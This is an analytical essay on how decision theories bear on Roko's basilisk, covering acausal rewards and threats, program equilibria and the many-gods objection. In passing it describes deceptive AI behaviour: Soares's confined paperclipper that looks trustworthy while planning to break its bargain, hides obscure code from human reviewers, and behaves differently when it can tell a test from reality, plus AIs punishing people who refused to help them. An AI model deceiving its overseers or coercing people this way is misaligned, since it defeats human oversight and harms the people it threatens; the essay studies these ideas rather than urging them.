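The last exception might apply to an AI like Roko's, which wants to save as many people as possible. Suppose the universe has many real branches, Bob exists in only some of them, and he cares equally about the people in all of them. He already knows that he exists in this branch, but if he is an AI that rewards helpers, AIs like him may exist in 51% of the branches instead of 50%. He can then favour a reward without ignoring anything he knows. EDT would recommend the reward if he had not learned whether Alice helped and his choice is good evidence of what people like her did. Armstrong classes this as ordinary acausal trade,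 because a distant branch is no different in principle from a distant part of our own universe.

### The updateless reply

Defenders of updatelessness can object that Armstrong's reasoning depends too much on when an agent first runs. Suppose Bob's programmers run him for one minute and then switch him off, and Alice's money raises the chance that they will restart him. During that minute, Bob could gain by adopting a policy of rewarding her, much as the hitchhiker gains by becoming someone who pays. Now suppose the programmers had skipped the one-minute test. Bob's code is the same, Alice reads the same lines, and her money helps him in the same way. By Armstrong's reasoning, Bob should reward her in the first case but not in the second.

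FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it, avoids this difference. An FDT agent who sees a full transparent box reasons that if her function returned "take both boxes" when she sees a full box, the box would probably be empty and her body would never carry out that output. Bob can reason the same way when he sees that his own program is running. If his function returned "keep" for that input, any machine would be slightly less likely ever to have run it. FDT therefore recommends that he reward Alice, provided that his initial probabilities leave open whether he exists.

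Armstrong could answer that the one-minute test matters because it gives Bob his only chance to gain anything from the policy, which fits his view that an agent needs some profit to justify a commitment. Defenders of FDT would say that the profit is the higher chance of existing, and that it doesn't matter whether Bob was around to receive it. Neither answer gives the other side a reason to change its view.

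The reply has some startling consequences. *You're in Newcomb's Box*, a LessWrong post from early 2011, describes a god called Prometheus who created only those human embryos he predicted would grow up to take just one box when offered two, each containing $100. Everyone who hears the offer already exists, and taking only one box costs them $100. But the reasoning that leads an FDT agent to leave the $1,000 in a transparent box also implies that she should leave the $100 here.

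In the comments, one reader asked whether people would still make the choice Prometheus selected for if Prometheus had created only those who would choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. He said he would take the million, however few of the people Prometheus created would do so, because he already knew what sort of person he was.

An updateless agent could also refuse the mutilation, if she would rather risk never existing than live that way. But she may have to give up a great deal. Suppose Bob's programmers predict him with 99% accuracy and run him only if they expect him to serve them. He has a 99% chance of existing if he would serve and a 1% chance if he would not. He should therefore serve them, by the updateless calculation, even if this leaves him with only 102 of his 10,000. In a comment, the post's author noticed this use of the argument and called it a "truly marvelous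 hack" for making an AI fulfil its creators' intentions. The hack would work only on an AI that was updateless about its own existence.

The author then replaces Prometheus with evolution, which "created" people because their ancestors had many children. The author argues that if one should take one box for Prometheus, one should also try to have many children for evolution. Where this would call for cheating or violence, the author suggests weighing a lower chance of having existed against one's other values, and still making some sacrifices. The author wanted readers to refute this conclusion.

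Evolution gives a person no updateless reason to have children, because nothing in the process that led to her birth predicted what she would decide. Her genes may affect both her chance of having been born and her wish for children, but FDT ignores that correlation, as it does in the smoking lesion problem. Similarly, an AI has no updateless reason to repay everything that contributed to its existence. It has such a reason only for people who predicted whether it would repay them, or who reasoned in the same way when they faced the same choice.

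One commenter said that parents might fit this description better than evolution does, because they make a similar decision about whether to have a child.

### Schwarz's Procreation case

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz bases his objection to FDT on that possibility. A man deciding whether to have children is certain that they would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might well not exist, and he would much rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. A man who follows CDT has no children and lives a much better life.

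The case requires fairly extreme numbers. Suppose the man values a childless life at 100, a miserable life at 60 and never existing at 0. FDT recommends having children only if a recommendation against it would have cut his chance of existing by more than 40%. If he thinks his father probably had other reasons for having him, FDT permits him to stay childless. But Schwarz can choose numbers for his example that make FDT recommend having children.

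A reader objected that no FDT agent could be in this situation. The man's father had children only because the same reasoning applied to him and his father, and so on back. There must be a first ancestor whose existence did not depend on this reasoning. He would have had no reason to make himself miserable, so he would have stayed childless and none of the others would have been born.

Schwarz replied that he had not meant the connection between father and son to be certain. Without that certainty, the reader's regress argument no longer works, because the first ancestor may have had children for some other reason, or may have wrongly believed that his own father followed FDT. The reader had also argued that, if the connection is uncertain, FDT agents do better because they are more likely to exist. Schwarz answered that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better.

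There is such a sense, but it requires counting people who are never born. Among the sons who exist, those who stay childless have 100 and those who have children have 60. If sons who never exist count as 0, a family that follows FDT may have the higher average. Bob's example works the same way. Among the AIs that exist, those that don't pay get 10,000 and those that pay get 9,980. If AIs that never exist are included, the average is 5,000 for not paying and 5,089.8 for paying.

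Procreation shows that the updateless calculation can require the man to ruin the only life he has to make it more likely that he would have had one. It does not show that the calculation is inconsistent, and the chain of identical reasoning involved is rare in real families. But someone who thinks the man should refuse because his existence is already settled has to say the same about Bob, whose existence is just as settled, even though paying is less painful for Bob because he loses only 20.

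A defender could try to keep most of updatelessness by having the agent update only on its own existence. Such an agent would pay the driver and the mugger, stay childless in Schwarz's case and keep the 20 from Alice. According to a comment on *EDT with updating double counts*, excluding worlds in which one does not exist makes no difference in normal situations, so this compromise would rarely affect anything else. Its weakness is that, in the one-minute test, whether Bob pays depends on whether his programmers briefly switched him on.

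The table shows what Bob does once he exists, assuming he cares only about his own world, faces no penalty for refusing and is sure he is not a simulation.

| Theory | Bob's choice |
|---|---|
| CDT | Keeps his resources |
| EDT, updating on his existence | Keeps his resources |
| EDT, setting aside his existence and any record of her help | Rewards Alice |
| TDT, if he updates on his existence | Keeps his resources |
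| UDT or FDT, with initial probabilities that leave his existence open | Rewards Alice |
| UDT or FDT, with initial probabilities that include his existence | Keeps his resources |

Alice cannot expect Bob to move from one row to another by thinking harder. As Armstrong points out, an FDT agent that has not accepted a pre-existence bargain never finds that it would gain by accepting one, so it has no reason to change its mind. Neither does an AI that would reward her, because it calculates that rewarding her is the better policy. Either kind of AI could be extremely intelligent, so Alice would have to know which kind its programmers are going to build.

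## What the earlier person must know about the later AI

Even if Alice knew that Bob's programmers would make him follow FDT, she could not count on a reward. Under FDT, Bob would reward her only if her help depended on what he would do. The example has so far assumed that she can predict his behavior well enough for her help to depend on it.

To drop that assumption, let h1 be the probability that Alice helps if Bob would reward her, and h0 the probability that she helps if he would keep his resources. In the simpler version of the example, where Bob exists whatever she does, his two policies are worth

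V(reward) = 80 × h1

V(keep) = 100 × h0

Rewarding her is better only if 80 × h1 is greater than 100 × h0, so she must be more than 1.25 times as likely to help if he would reward her as if he would not. The difference between h1 and h0 is the sensitivity of her choice to his policy.

EDT gave the same ratio before Bob looked at the record, but its probabilities described what Bob could infer about Alice from his choice. The probabilities here describe what she would have done if his decision function had returned a different answer.

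| How Alice decides | h1 | h0 | Value of rewarding | Value of keeping | What Bob does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reads his code without error | 1 | 0 | 80 | 0 | Rewards her |
| She forecasts him correctly 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 72 | 10 | Rewards her |
| She forecasts him correctly 55% of the time | 0.55 | 0.45 | 44 | 45 | Keeps his resources |
| She guesses, and helps half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 50 | Keeps his resources |
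| She helps whatever he would do | 1 | 1 | 80 | 100 | Keeps his resources |

Alice's guess about whether Bob will reward her can be well informed and still give him no reason to do so. Suppose she believes that a quarter of the AIs like Bob reward their helpers, and she helps him because that is above her threshold of 0.2. Bob's own decision has no influence on her estimate, so she would help him either way, and he keeps the 20. If the other AIs reason as he does, they keep their resources too, and her estimate was too high.

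Sensitivity also limits how large a reward Bob will give. If the reward costs him c, he should give it only if

c < 100 × (1 − h0 / h1)

If Alice forecasts Bob correctly 51% of the time, this limit is about 3.9. In the example, Bob gives up 20 to provide a reward worth 50 to Alice, or 2.5 for each unit he gives up. At that rate, the largest reward he would give her is worth about 9.8, less than the 10 she loses by helping. No bargain is then possible, even if she were certain to receive the reward.

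The condition is slightly easier to meet in the case where her help raises Bob's chance of existing from 50% to 51%. In that case, h1 has to be more than about 1.11 times h0, because Bob gives up the 20 only in the worlds where he exists.

### An AI that nobody can read

In 2022, Soares used this condition to argue against the hope that a powerful AI with alien goals would leave humanity a share of the universe because it followed a logical decision theory. He began with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the million is in the box whatever the agent does. An agent that follows a logical decision theory takes both boxes in this variant, because it gives up the extra thousand only when the predictor's act depends on the agent's choice.

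His main example is a paperclipper, an AI whose only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. Someone has confined it to a computer and will release it if it would then give humanity half the universe. She examines its code, sees something that looks like a logical decision theory, and thinks there is a 50% chance it would keep the bargain. Releasing it would then give humanity a quarter of the universe on average, which may be more than she expects from the next AI somebody builds.

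Soares argues that if she releases it for this reason, she gets nothing. Many AIs that would break the bargain look the same to her, and she would release them for the same reason. Breaking the bargain doesn't make the paperclipper's release less likely, and it doubles the number of paperclips. In the notation above, keeping a promise of half the universe benefits the paperclipper only if h1 is more than twice h0, and here the two are equal.

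The paperclipper has a reason to make its intentions readable, since a person who could confirm them would release it. But it has a stronger reason to look trustworthy while planning to keep everything, just as Bob does best if Alice trusts him and he doesn't pay.

An AI with some control over its own design could act on this preference without giving up other bargains. Soares imagines one that adds a few obscure parts to its mind. A human who reads the code understands most of it, concludes that the AI is cooperative, and assumes the rest is just complicated. An alien superintelligence also understands the obscure parts, which contain a rule to cooperate only with agents that can discover a certain password. The AI then breaks its bargain with the human while keeping its bargains with the alien.

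People are probably more likely to approve of a friendly AI than of a hostile one, but Soares points out that this is a different kind of sensitivity, because it compares two AIs with different goals. A given paperclipper's choice should depend on whether the person would have noticed if its own code had led to the other answer.

A much smaller reward requires much less sensitivity. One star system is something like a trillionth of a trillionth of the resources within reach of Earth. By the formula for c, an AI should give up a star system if its honesty made its release more likely by even that proportion. Soares guesses that a superintelligence could rule out even so small an effect by studying what the person had looked at and what she had missed. He notes that the required confidence takes no more evidence than several dozen coin tosses provide. This is the weakest step in his argument,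 because the AI would need to be almost perfectly certain that it had overlooked no way the person might have picked up on its intentions. His case against larger rewards doesn't rely on this step.

Even a readable AI would leave the person with practical problems:

- She has to find out how much the AI would really give and make her decision depend on that. Otherwise it can offer almost nothing.
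- The AI needs an exact idea of what she values. The 50 in the running example assumes that Bob knows what Alice would count as a reward.
- If other teams are close behind with similar AIs, one of those may be willing to accept a worse deal.

Soares thinks that anyone able to solve these problems would hardly need the bargain. It should be easier to confirm that an AI will do good things than that it will do them because of a bargain, so that person could build an AI that does good things without one. This applies to people who build AIs, but Alice may have only money to give, and she might welcome a bargain with an AI she couldn't redesign. She would still need someone reliable to tell her how the AI will decide.

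*Logical Decision Theories* (Noosphere89, 2022), a short reply to Soares, suggests that people may be able to get this knowledge. Researchers are looking for ways to make an AI reveal what it knows, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. If they succeed, a person could learn whether an AI intends to keep its promise instead of relying on appearances. Noosphere89 also expects AIs to improve slowly enough for people to keep understanding them. If both happened, that would satisfy the condition for an AI that is already running, but it wouldn't help Alice, who has to decide before there is an AI to examine.

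### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied agents that have the knowledge Alice lacks. In a program game, each player submits a program, which reads the other program's source code before choosing a move. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept of program equilibrium in 2004. Two programs are in program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

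Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a simple program, CliqueBot, that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, the programs cooperate, and if one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects against it. But CliqueBot also defects against a program that does exactly the same thing in slightly different code.

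A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. If both try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. One solution is for each program to skip the simulation with a small probability, so that the chain eventually ends. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), known programs of this type work poorly with more than two players, and even with two they cannot sustain all the outcomes that Tennenholtz showed to be possible.

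Barasz and colleagues avoid the endless chain by using proofs. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, and mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter:

1. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate.
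2. If X has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, and X will be true. The programs can prove this much by inspecting each other's code.
3. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" can also prove X.
4. So X has a proof. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

As long as FairBot's logic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it. It also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages. The result holds for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, if that limit is high enough.

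Alice and Bob's problem is similarly circular. Bob rewards Alice only if her help depended on his policy, and she helps only if she can establish that he will reward her. Löb's theorem shows that programs that can prove things about each other can cooperate in such a situation without either moving first. But the result doesn't apply if Alice gives a reward only a 50% chance, because she hasn't proved that Bob will reward her.

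FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste and propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the unconditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues defend this defection with the example of someone who has a cold. She could regard the virus as cooperating, since it hasn't mutated into something worse, but nobody would think she should repay it by infecting her friends. An FDT Bob likewise gives nothing to an Alice who would have helped him anyway.

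### When the other side sees only part of the program

These results assume a great deal of knowledge. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) state in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that their results hold when each side can fully see the other's true operating procedures.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption. In its model, each program receives only a signal about which program it faces. A player has "undetectable deviations" if she can always swap her program for one that makes whatever move she prefers and sends the same signal. The paper proves that if both players can do this and neither randomises, the only equilibria they can reach are those of the ordinary game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

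Duclaux and colleagues also prove a one-sided version, which applies to Bob. Suppose he can replace a program that rewards Alice with one that looks the same to her but keeps the 20. Then he would keep the 20 in any such equilibrium where she helped. She would do better by refusing, so she doesn't help in any equilibrium of this kind. Soares reached the same conclusion about the paperclipper without a formal model.

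Partial knowledge can be enough if it concerns the right things. Duclaux and colleagues ran prisoner's dilemmas among eight simple programs and varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent the signal removed. They also varied the programs' caution, meaning how probable a suitable opponent had to be before a program would cooperate. With caution at 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, there was a fully cooperative equilibrium when the signal removed 48% of the uncertainty, but not when it removed 47%. With caution at 0.5, 14% was enough. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when they could identify the opponent exactly.

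The exact percentages depend on the eight programs, and both players knew the list. Alice has no list of the AIs that people might build, so she can't tell how much of her uncertainty a given clue removes.

Testing an early version of Bob wouldn't fully solve this. Duclaux and colleagues note that a player observed only through tests can behave differently on any input the tests didn't cover. Tests therefore deter cheating only if the program can't tell a test from the real situation. Bob decides whether to pay after Alice has helped and he has resources to spend, and an AI may find that situation easy to tell apart from a test.

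### What a person and a future AI lack

Barasz and colleagues say their theorems do not yet show that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. They call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial and say the calculations may be too long to carry out. They see only the slightest analogy between this exchange and people's ability to read one another.

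A person and a future AI fit this setting less well than two people would. Alice has to act before Bob's code exists. Even if she could study an earlier system, the AI that decides whether to reward her may be a distant successor, or may have rewritten itself. A large AI system is also likely to consist of numbers learned in training, so she can't search it for a line of code that rewards her.

Bob also needs to know how Alice made her decision. Suppose he finds a record of her gift but can't tell whether she read his code or guessed. He has to consider everyone who might have left such a record. If guessers help half the time and readers always forecast him correctly, he should reward his helpers only if more than one person in nine is a reader. If there are fewer readers than that, an Alice who did everything right gets no reward, because Bob can't distinguish her from the guessers.

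This lack of knowledge is the second obstacle Yudkowsky saw in Roko's argument. Under his theory, even two players who are trying to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma can do so only if each knows certain things about the other. Two AIs with detailed knowledge of each other might manage it, but he thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, could become a target for an AI's blackmail even by trying. A person who hopes for a reward from an AI lacks the same knowledge.

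If Alice accepts all this, she will settle on a low estimate of p, her probability of a reward. Bob may still reward her because he is grateful, because his programmers required it, or because he wants a good reputation. His decision theory makes a reward little more likely as long as she can't tell how he will decide.

### Many possible AIs

Alice has also considered only one AI so far. Many could come to exist, and some might want her to do the opposite of what Bob wants. A rival that would have preferred Bob never to gain power could reward people who refused to help him, or punish people who did. Suppose that exactly one of the following AIs comes to power, and that Alice gives each the probability shown:

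| The AI that comes to power | Probability | Effect on Alice if she helped Bob | Effect on her if she refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, who rewards his helpers | 25% | +50 | 0 |
| An AI that rewards people who refused to help Bob | 6% | 0 | +50 |
| An AI that punishes Bob's helpers | 4% | −50 | 0 |
| An AI that does not respond | 65% | 0 | 0 |
| Average, after the 10 that helping costs | | 0.5 | 3 |

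If she considered only Bob, helping would be worth 2.5 to her. Once she includes the two rivals, she does better by refusing, even though Bob is more likely than the two of them combined. Helping is better only if the probability that it brings her the 50 exceeds the probability that it loses her 50 by more than 0.2.

The blog post *Thoughts on Roko's basilisk* (2020) makes the related objection that the definition of Roko's AI is arbitrary, since one could as easily describe an AI that tortures the close families of the people who failed to build it. A similar result holds in program games, where no way of behaving is safe against every possible opponent. Barasz and colleagues show that for any two of their proof-based programs that ever behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other.

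But possible AIs aren't equally likely. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet such contrived programs in practice. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one* says that an AI isn't a random draw from all possible minds, even if nobody can control its goals. The objection therefore has to rest on how likely people are to build each kind of AI, so Alice can't dismiss Bob merely by imagining his opposite.

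Pascal's wager has prompted the same dispute, known as the many-gods objection. Pascal compared belief in one God with disbelief, but a different god might reward different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* describe an "ecumenical" reply, that one should still choose some god and hope to have chosen correctly, and two answers to it. One is that an infinite reward could come from something other than a god, such as a machine that gives supreme pleasure to people whatever they believe. The other is that there might be what the philosopher Michael Martin called a "perverse master", who punishes those who bet on him and rewards those who don't.

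An AI that punished its own helpers would be a perverse master too, and FDT gives it no reason to discourage help that it could use. A competitor of Bob's is a more plausible threat to the argument, because it has an ordinary interest in Bob getting less help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* lists replies to the many-gods objection, including one about "genuine options". Similarly, limiting Alice's table to AIs that people have a real chance of building would remove most invented opponents, but not Bob's competitors.

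The sensitivity condition also applies to the competing AIs. An AI that rewards people for refusing to help Bob gains nothing by doing so if they would have refused anyway. If Alice can't predict what any of these AIs would do, she should lower her estimates for all of them, and the 10 she would lose by helping is then reason enough not to help. The many-AIs objection is strongest when she thinks some of them would respond for other reasons, such as gratitude or spite.

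### Huge rewards at tiny probabilities

A defender might answer that the reward could be far larger than 50. Philosophy Now's *Pascals Artificial Intelligence Wager* explains that the reward in Pascal's wager is infinite, so even an extremely low probability of God's existence is supposed to be enough to justify belief. In Pasternack's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, the argument is that one possible outcome of belief has a greater expected utility than any outcome of the alternatives, and the other outcomes of belief are at least as good as theirs. Belief loses this advantage if another god offers an infinite reward for disbelief.

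A version with finite stakes is called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks someone for her wallet and promises to use magical powers to do an enormous amount of good if she hands it over. She thinks he is almost certainly lying. But he can keep raising the benefit he promises, and unless her confidence in him falls just as quickly, the expected utility of handing it over eventually exceeds the value of the wallet. Most people think she should keep it. They disagree about why, and some propose that a rational agent should ignore probabilities below a certain level.

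Suppose a reward would be worth a trillion to Alice. For helping to be justified, her chance of receiving it only needs to be one in 100 billion higher if she helps than if she refuses. People who worry about Roko's argument have pointed out that the two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal, but nobody can estimate them closely enough to say which is larger. A person who acts on her best guess anyway will let a slight change of mind about some remote possibility reverse her whole life plan.

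Unlike the reward in Pascal's wager, Bob's reward uses up resources, which limits how much Alice can expect. However well she forecasts him, an FDT Bob never gives up more than her help brings him. If she can offer only a small donation, she can expect an enormous reward only if Bob could provide it while giving up almost nothing. A superintelligence in a rich future might be able to. It would then have reason to reward her if her choice were even slightly sensitive to whether it would, so the remaining question would be whether Soares is right that an AI could rule out even that much sensitivity.

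### Trading with most AIs, or trusting one

Andrew Critch, who has worked on the theory of programs that read each other, thinks it is a mistake to consider bargains with a single distant agent. He proposes asking instead what most agents able to make such bargains would value, since many of them might reward the same conduct. An occasional AI that punishes what others reward would then matter little, and no one would need to simulate a particular mind. Critch expects arguments about what agents in general would endorse to take much less computation than simulation, and to avoid the endless chain for the same reason that proofs do.

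His main candidate for a widely shared value is respect for boundaries, such as asking for consent before entering someone's home or changing someone's beliefs. He compares the search for such norms to what moral philosophers already do. If he is right, Alice has some extra reason to be honest and considerate, but his argument gives her no special reason to help Bob come to power. He also strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover these norms and obey them.

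This proposal also has trouble meeting the sensitivity condition. Any one of the many traders could benefit from Alice's good conduct without contributing to her reward, and she would be unlikely to notice. One reader of Critch's proposal added that the more powerful an agent is, the less it needs to cooperate.

Armstrong studied bargains of this type and concluded that most of the difficulties are practical. The other traders exist only in the would-be trader's imagination. They may be too unusual to guess at, want things that nobody else can supply, or disagree about what counts as a fair division. Their designers may have built them not to trade. He describes a "double decrease" in which, when there are fewer traders, each has less to gain and so also contributes less. But he allows that there could be so many potential traders that a great deal of trade happens anyway.

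A defender can also do the opposite and rely on one particular rewarder. Alice needs only a probability above 0.2, and she may know someone who deserves that much confidence. Suppose a researcher who may one day control a powerful AI has argued publicly for years that people should pay in cases like Parfit's hitchhiker. Alice helps him and expects him to reward her if he succeeds.

This reply can meet the sensitivity condition. Suppose Alice is 60% likely to find the researcher convincing if he is the kind of person who pays, and 40% likely if he is not. With the usual numbers, paying is worth 48 to him and keeping is worth 40, so he should pay. If Alice initially thought he was equally likely to be either kind, finding him convincing makes her 60% confident of a reward, which is three times the confidence she needs.

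The calculation gives the researcher a reason to pay because he already exists and his past conduct depends partly on the trait that will lead him to pay or not. If he would have written the same things in either case, h1 and h0 are equal again, and his writings give him no reason to pay. Critics of this reply say that someone like him would pay because he values reciprocity, which would suit Alice just as well. She has no comparable connection to an AI that nobody has built, unless people like him can determine how it will treat those who helped and can show her that they have done so.

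## Why threats differ from rewards

So far, Bob could offer Alice a reward. Roko's argument was about punishment, which requires only a small change to the example. If Alice helps, she loses 10, Bob gains 100, and he leaves her alone. If she refuses, he harms her by 50 and loses 20 himself in doing so.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice helps | −10 | 100 |
| Alice refuses and Bob harms her | −50 | −20 |
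| Alice refuses and Bob does not harm her | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Alice treats Bob's policy as settled and thinks there is a probability q that he would harm her if she refused. She then loses 50q on average by refusing and 10 by helping. Judged as a single act, helping is better if q is above 0.2, the same threshold as for the reward.

Bob loses 20 when a promise works but nothing when a threat works, because he then has nobody to punish. The threat leaves Alice with −10, compared with 40 under the reward, and makes her worse off than if Bob had been unable to respond to her choice.

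A threat that fails is another matter. Let h1 now be the probability that Alice helps if Bob would punish a refusal, and h0 the probability that she helps if he would not. His policies are worth

V(punish refusal) = 100 × h1 − 20 × (1 − h1)

V(leave refusers alone) = 100 × h0

| How Alice decides | h1 | h0 | Value of punishing | Value of not punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reads his code without error and gives in to threats | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
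| She forecasts him correctly 90% of the time and gives in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 88 | 10 |
| She forecasts him correctly 55% of the time and gives in | 0.55 | 0.45 | 46 | 45 |
| She guesses, and helps half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 50 |
| She refuses whatever he would do | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0 |

If Alice would refuse anyway, Bob loses 20 by punishing her and gains nothing. If he predicts this, he has no reason to threaten her. He also has no reason to threaten her if she guesses, because punishment would then lose him 20 each time she refuses and get him no extra help.

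Threats also work badly when most people ignore them. Suppose ten people hear of Bob, and only one of them would respond to a promise or a threat. A promise gains him 80, while a threat gains him 100 from that one person but loses him 180 when he punishes the other nine. With these numbers, punishment can be worthwhile only if more than one person in six gives in. If Bob lost only 0.01 by punishing someone, about one in 10,000 would be enough.

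### Two cases in which refusal protects the agent

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent, and publishing it would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that, once started, sends the agent a letter demanding $1,000 and publishes the information unless the agent pays within 24 hours. She can't stop it after that. Because she doesn't want the information published, she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and her predictions are always correct.

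An agent who follows CDT or EDT takes it as given that the program is running, so she pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer started the program because she foresaw this. The agent would have paid beforehand to bind herself to refuse.

An FDT agent who has received the letter compares two outputs of her decision function. If it returns "pay", the blackmailer predicted that and sent the letter, and she loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", the blackmailer predicted that and never started the program. She therefore refuses, and a blackmailer who can predict this does not threaten her.

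If the blackmailer sometimes errs, refusing has a price. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the agents who would refuse. A policy of refusing then loses $900 on average, while a policy of paying always attracts the letter and loses $1,000. FDT still recommends refusing, even to an agent who has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. Above an error rate of 0.1%, FDT recommends paying. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which the agent pays, which by its own arithmetic is too low and may be a slip for 0.11%.)

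Soares and Fallenstein use the name "Counterfactual Blackmail" for the case of the stock-market AI and the researcher with a virus. Once the virus is released, CDT recommends that the AI pay the researcher $100 million to avoid losing $150 million, although beforehand it recommends binding the AI to refuse.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the AI should pick the best policy and then carry it out, whatever it observes. In effect, the AI acts as though it can't tell whether it is really looking at the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction. That is enough to protect it here, but in Retro Blackmail, where the researcher works from the AI's original code, the AI must also treat that code's choice as its own.

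The larger the demand is relative to the harm, the more often the threat can be carried out against those who would refuse before refusing becomes the worse policy. If a policy of paying always attracts the demand, the stock-market AI does better with a policy of refusing as long as the researcher releases the virus against fewer than two-thirds of the AIs that would refuse. For Alice, who would lose 10 by giving in and 50 if harmed, the limit is 20%.

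This limit looks like her earlier threshold but applies to a different probability. Alice might be 90% sure that Bob punishes people who refuse, yet think there is only a 1% chance that he would have adopted this policy towards people certain to refuse. CDT and FDT recommend different choices if Bob has already settled his policy based on a forecast of her choice.

Unlike someone who has already received a blackmail letter, Alice decides before Bob exists, so her policy can causally affect his. If she resolves now never to give in, and he can later find this out, then even under CDT the resolution has the advantage of removing his motive to threaten her. She may not need a special decision theory to keep the resolution, since pride can have the same effect, as Schwarz pointed out.

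### Accepting offers and ignoring threats

In his 2010 reply to Roko, which LessWrong reprints, Yudkowsky proposed an equilibrium in which people "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". He called this obvious but admitted that timeless decision theory was not yet developed enough to prove it.

Suppose Alice and Bob can predict each other, and Bob can promise a reward, threaten a punishment or do neither.

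| Alice's policy | What Bob does | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to promises and threats | Threatens her | −10 | 100 |
| Responds only to threats | Threatens her | −10 | 100 |
| Responds to neither | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Responds only to promises | Promises a reward | 40 | 80 |

Alice does best by responding only to promises. If she also responded to threats, Bob would prefer to threaten her, because a successful threat requires less of him than a successful promise.

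Yudkowsky later defended the same policy by comparing an agent to a rock. Nobody has a reason to threaten a rock, because it will do the same thing whatever anyone says. Behaving like a rock is easy, so a rational agent should never do worse than one. But a rock can't accept a good offer, so an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers but not to threats.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with a prisoner's dilemma that has a third option, Nuke, which leaves both players with −100. A player might threaten to choose Nuke unless the other player cooperates and lets him defect. He would have no reason to threaten a rock that always defects. Yudkowsky allowed one exception, for opponents who will accept a loss to punish a particular way of making decisions.

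### What makes an offer a threat

To follow this policy, Alice has to tell threats from offers. The distinction depends on the baseline, which is what Bob would have done if her choice had not been at stake.

Suppose Bob can give anyone a benefit worth 50, and he gives it only to people who helped him. Alice gets 40 if she helps and 0 if she refuses, as in the reward version. If Bob would otherwise have given the benefit to nobody, he has made her an offer. But if he is a generous AI that would otherwise have given it to everyone, she would have had 50 without helping. Compared with that, she loses 10 by helping and 50 by refusing, as in the threat version. Roko's AI, which wants to help as many people as possible, might well be generous in this way.

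Lawyers have the same difficulty, because courts condemn some threats to do lawful things and allow others. In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, Elhauge (2016) proposes that such a threat is coercive only if it is "contrived", meaning that the threatened act would not have happened if nobody could have made the threat. A bank's warning that it will repossess a borrower's house is not contrived if the bank would take the house anyway to recover its money. She would be unwise to ignore that warning on principle. By this test, the generous Bob is making a threat and the Bob who would have given nothing is making an offer.

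The test is harder to apply when nobody planned the threat. Imagine that photographers can make a living only in places where adulterous couples meet, because the couples pay them to destroy the pictures. A photographer who works there may never have intended to threaten anyone, but he is there because people pay. Training might similarly give an AI a habit of punishing people, even if the AI never worked out that punishment would influence them.

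A defender of FDT can answer that the theory doesn't need to define "threat". Alice only has to compare policies, and she should refuse if a policy of giving in would attract enough extra demands to outweigh the harm it prevents. But she still has to know how Bob would have acted if he had expected a different response from her.

The answer also limits when an agent should refuse threats. In the discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, one participant says that UDT and FDT agents swerve to avoid a boulder if swerving has no connection with whether more boulders come. An AI is like that boulder if its programmers gave it a fixed rule to punish without considering how anyone would respond. Under FDT, as under CDT, Alice should then help if the probability of punishment is above 0.2.

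### Commitment races

A more serious problem is that Bob might decide to punish refusers without first considering whether Alice will refuse. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, compares such situations to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve or crash. Agents who care only about future consequences will therefore race to commit, and if both commit before learning what the other has done, they crash.

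Kokotajlo points out that the winner of the race is the one whose commitment the other learns about before making their own, regardless of who commits earlier in time. Bob could therefore win even though Alice lived earlier, if she worked out his commitment before she committed to refusing.

A commitment to resist threats can itself cause conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each bind themselves to punish bullies severely. They use different formulas for a fair division, so a demand that seems reasonable to one seems like bullying to the other. When they meet years later, they go to war. He does not claim this is the likely outcome, and he is unsure how serious the whole problem is.

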